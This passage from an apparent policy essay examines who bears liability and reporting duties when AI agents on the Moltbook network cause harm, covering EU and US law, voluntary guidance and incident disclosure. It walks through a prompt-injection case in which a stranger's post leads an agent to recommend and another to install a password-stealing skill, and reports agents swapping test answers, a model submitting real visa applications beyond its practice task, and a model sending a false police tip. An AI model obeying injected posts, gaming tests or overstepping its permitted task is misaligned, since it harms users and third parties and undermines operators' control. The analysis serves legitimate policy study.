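The company that runs the model sees more of the exchange than Meta does. OpenClaw sends the context window with each call, so the company's servers receive the stranger's post, Jana's instructions and the model's request to install the skill. The company could train the model to refuse, block the request or close Jana's account. But to look for malicious posts, it would also have to scan her private conversations. Jana could also switch to a model that she downloads and runs herself. Its developer would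 not see the exchange and would have no account to close.

A state can order any of these parties to act if it can find them and has jurisdiction. The EU can reach Meta and the model company because both do business there. It would have much more trouble reaching an anonymous operator who runs a downloaded model on a rented server abroad.

| Party | Platform rules | Technical isolation | Permission limits |
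|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | Yes, on its own site | Only between accounts on its site | No, but it can give advice |
| Operator | No | Yes, for its own agents | Yes, for its own agents |
| Model developer | No, but it can set terms for using its model | Only for agents it runs | Partly, by refusing requests |
| State | By ordering the platform | By ordering operators or developers | By ordering operators or developers |

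### Moltbook's terms before and after the sale

*Meta Updates Moltbook Terms to Make Users Liable for AI Agent Actions* (Shapiro, 2026) reports that until March 2026, Moltbook had five short rules. These described agents as responsible for what they posted, and humans were expected to monitor and manage them. Within days of the sale, new terms replaced these rules. They give agents no legal standing and make users "solely responsible" for anything their agents do or fail to do. According to AIChief's *Moltbook's New AI Rules*, this applies whether the agents act "autonomously or otherwise", and whether or not anyone intended the result. Users also agree not to treat agents' posts as a substitute for their own judgement.

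The old rule was useless to anyone seeking compensation, since an agent has no money. The new clause names someone who might be able to pay, but it doesn't settle who should pay compensation over the calendar skill. Jana is solely responsible for her agent's recommendation, and Tom for his agent's decision to install it. Meta could also point out that Tom had agreed not to rely on what agents post.

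The terms are a contract between Meta and its users, so they don't bind a bank that loses money through Tom's stolen password, and they can't cancel duties the law imposes on Meta. They also wouldn't necessarily protect Meta if the harm came from the instruction file, which Meta writes, not a user. The clause mainly helps Meta, which can suspend Jana without showing that she knew about the post.

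### When the operator never saw the message

Jana was asleep when her agent read the post, and she couldn't have predicted it. Holding her liable may look both unfair and pointless.

But courts don't always require people to foresee the exact event. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), post office workers left an open manhole surrounded by paraffin lamps. A lamp fell in and exploded, and a boy was badly burned. Nobody could have foreseen the explosion, but the House of Lords found for the boy because a burn from a lamp was foreseeable. Jana couldn't have foreseen this particular post either, but security companies had warned publicly that strangers would use posts and skills to steal passwords. A court could ask whether she had taken reasonable precautions, such as keeping her passwords off that machine or requiring her approval before the agent installed anything.

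A business's failure to foresee what its agent would do may matter even less. EDRM's *Moltbook and the Rise of AI Agent Networks* (2026) points out that many legal systems could treat an agent that a company has configured as its authorised representative. The company might then be responsible for the agent much as it is for a careless employee, even if no manager noticed the carelessness.

Liability can therefore work without anyone reading the messages, because it gives operators a reason to set permission limits beforehand. It works much less well against false claims, which permission limits mostly don't block. To prevent false claims, Jana would have had to check her agent's posts herself or stop it from posting.

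Proof and payment are also difficult. The records that show what Jana's agent read are on her computer, and she may have deleted them. Tran points out that an operator can run many agents and deny owning them. Even an honest operator may not be able to pay. If 1,000 people each lost €200 because of a recommendation from Jana's agent, the losses would total €200,000. A state could reasonably require insurance from a company that runs thousands of agents, but it's hard to see how it would enforce that on hobbyists.

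The makers of the software may not have to pay either. New EU product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, cover software but exclude free open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. In the United States, MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that Scott Kupor, vice chair of the White House's new AI task force, pointed to product liability law as one way to hold developers accountable. But legal experts cited in The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the 'Super Intelligence' task force will push AI* warn that legislators didn't write product liability and anti-hacking laws with AI models in mind.

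### What European law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act applies to platforms that store posts for users in the EU. Under Article 16, anyone can notify the platform of illegal content, and the platform must deal with the notice promptly and carefully. If the notice makes the illegality plain and the platform leaves the post up, the platform can lose its protection from liability. These duties suit agents' posts fairly well because they depend on whether the content is illegal, not on whether a person wrote it. A post spreading a password-stealing skill would probably count as illegal content. Most false claims about software or investments aren't illegal, so the duties wouldn't cover them.

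Article 17, which requires platforms to explain removals, fits less well. The act defines a user as a person or a legal entity, so Moltbook must explain a removal to Jana, not her agent. This duty applies only if Moltbook has the user's contact details, which it may lack for the many agents that nobody has claimed. The duty also doesn't cover deceptive commercial content posted in bulk, which includes much of Moltbook's spam.

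The act also requires platforms, under Article 23, to suspend the processing of notices from anyone who frequently submits plainly unfounded ones. That would help against an operator who used eighty-eight accounts to report an honest post, if Moltbook could tell that they belonged to one person. Article 8 prevents EU governments from imposing a general duty to monitor, so they couldn't order Moltbook to scan every post, though Moltbook can choose to.

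The EU AI Act puts its relevant duties on model developers. Under Article 55, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against cyberattacks and report serious incidents "without undue delay". Nolan gives reporting deadlines of 15 days, or two days for the most severe cases, but these come from a voluntary code of practice.

A regulator could perhaps argue that a developer can't reduce the risk from its own agents without isolating them, but Article 55 doesn't mention isolation or permission limits. The act's duties for users of AI systems also don't apply to people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so Jana has none of them.

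### What American law requires

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act generally protects American platforms from liability for what others post. It would probably protect Moltbook from claims over Jana's post, because her agent wrote it and Moltbook only published it. The law leaves platforms free to moderate, but mostly doesn't require them to.

No federal law generally requires AI developers to disclose dangerous behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). Companies listed on a stock exchange must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors, but that rule concerns incidents affecting the company's own systems, so it may not apply when a company's agent breaks into someone else's. All fifty states also require companies to tell people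 when a breach exposes certain personal data. Those laws could apply to a leak from Moltbook's database, but are unlikely to cover passwords stolen from Jana's own computer.

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish and follow a safety framework. Merken and Scarcella report fines of up to $1 million per violation. A developer that promises isolation in its framework must therefore provide it, though the law doesn't itself require isolation. The Federal Trade Commission could also act against a company that makes false claims about its safeguards.

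SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but it defines them narrowly. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Catastrophe means more than fifty deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Agents swapping test answers on an old wiki would probably not qualify. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that the transparency laws passed so far in the US would not cover such events.

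New York and Illinois have also passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* (2026) reports that in late October a California state senator proposed another bill, which would require large developers to devote a set share of their research to safety and have outsiders verify it. These laws and proposals are aimed at companies that build powerful models and place no requirements on a hobbyist with an OpenClaw agent.

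### Guidance and promises

The most specific official advice on isolation is voluntary. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI) was published on 16 October 2026 by the US standards and security agencies NIST, NSA and CISA. It advises organisations to limit each agent's access to what its task needs, use infrastructure only once where possible, and restrict communication between agents to intended channels. Network access should go through a monitored gateway, ideally to a fixed list of addresses. Developers are also told to expect agents to find and exploit mistakes in the setup.

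That advice covers most of what went wrong in July, but it is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. It says only that the practices "may also apply" to those who deploy them. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, from January 2026, is closer to Jana's situation. It recommends that organisations deploying agents limit the agents' autonomy and access to tools and data. It is also voluntary, and it is written for organisations, not for people at home.

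The White House accord that leading AI companies signed in September is also voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). Trump then set up the Super Intelligence Force, a task force with 120 days to recommend how to oversee AI. It has no statutory authority, according to Stan's *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026). UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* reports that the task force has since called incident reporting a national security duty and not a voluntary step, but has announced no penalties and no way to check compliance. Until Congress or an agency with legal powers acts, a company that ignores this duty mainly risks displeasing the administration, though that may be a strong incentive to comply for companies that want government contracts.

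| Rule or commitment | Mainly addressed to | Binding? | Isolation or permission limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | Platforms | Yes | No |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable models | Yes | Not named |
| California's SB 53 | Large developers | Yes | Only if the company's own framework promises them |
| US agencies' key practices | Organisations training or testing agents | No | Recommends both |
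| Singapore's framework | Organisations deploying agents | No | Recommends limits |
| White House accord | Companies that signed it | No | None reported |

### Making companies disclose incidents

OpenAI's silence about DseWiki turned incident disclosure into a political issue. After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress had asked the company whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them, Pat Ryan, complained that it had refused to answer. Nolan reports that Alex Bores, a New York legislator, asked whether OpenAI's report to the European Commission showed the need for mandatory rules. But the date of OpenAI's report isn't public, so it's unclear whether European law made the company disclose anything sooner.

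People affected by an incident most urgently need to know about it, because they may have to repair something. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by an executive at the security company Mitiga, reports that OpenAI told Australia about a breach 84 days after it happened, and that Google took roughly four months to confirm one involving its Gemini model. The executive counts about 30 incidents that four AI companies disclosed between July and October, and estimates that the real number is probably more than 80. About half of the disclosed incidents reached an outside party.

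Reports would also let people compare incidents across companies. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, argues that near-misses are especially useful because they can show which safeguards repeatedly come close to failing. Reports could also help supply the missing failure rate for isolation, but only if companies said how many isolated environments they ran.

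Companies have reason to hesitate before reporting incidents candidly. Hoefer points out that a candid report would help a plaintiff or prosecutor by explaining what failed, when engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. If reports become evidence, lawyers will probably make them vague. A law could protect what a company writes in a promptly filed report while leaving the company liable for the harm. The task force may be moving in this direction. Emergent's undated *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting* reports that the task force has urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents. But too much protection would let a company escape penalties for carelessness by reporting it.

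Legislators also have to decide what counts as an incident. OpenAI defended its silence partly by saying that the industry had no standard for disclosing such behaviour. The US agencies have since offered one, which defines a control incident as significant uninstructed action by an agent that compromises the limits its operator set, whether or not it affects anyone outside. Hoefer describes a case in which an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice visa form. When the form failed to load, the model found the real one on the State Department's website. Anthropic's models submitted 20 incomplete applications this way between May and August. The case seems to fit the definition, even though nobody had hacked the model and the department's systems were unharmed.

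A reporting deadline doesn't help if the company hasn't noticed the incident. An Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July. Anthropic took 72 days to detect it and told the police in early October. Under a rule requiring a report within three days of discovery, the police would have heard at most a few days sooner, so a reporting duty needs a monitoring duty alongside it.

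Several proposals would make reporting compulsory. A House bill introduced in June would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill that would require large developers to report major safety incidents to the Department of Commerce. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that this bill would also override some state laws on incident reporting. A weak federal definition could leave the public with less information than the states would have required. Jay Clayton, who heads the task force, said in October that it was considering mandatory reporting, but Bloomberg's *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* still describes the administration as rejecting calls for more oversight.

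These rules would do little about the calendar skill. The US agencies treat an action caused by prompt injection as instructed, so an agent that follows a post's instructions to install malware hasn't caused a control incident. Jana's agent might therefore fall outside the definition, and Jana isn't the kind of company these bills cover anyway. Moltbook is best placed to report, since it can trace a post's readers. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to alert the authorities when they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety, but password theft seldom does. To protect Tom, a legislator could require the platform to warn every operator whose agent had fetched a post before the platform removed it as malicious.
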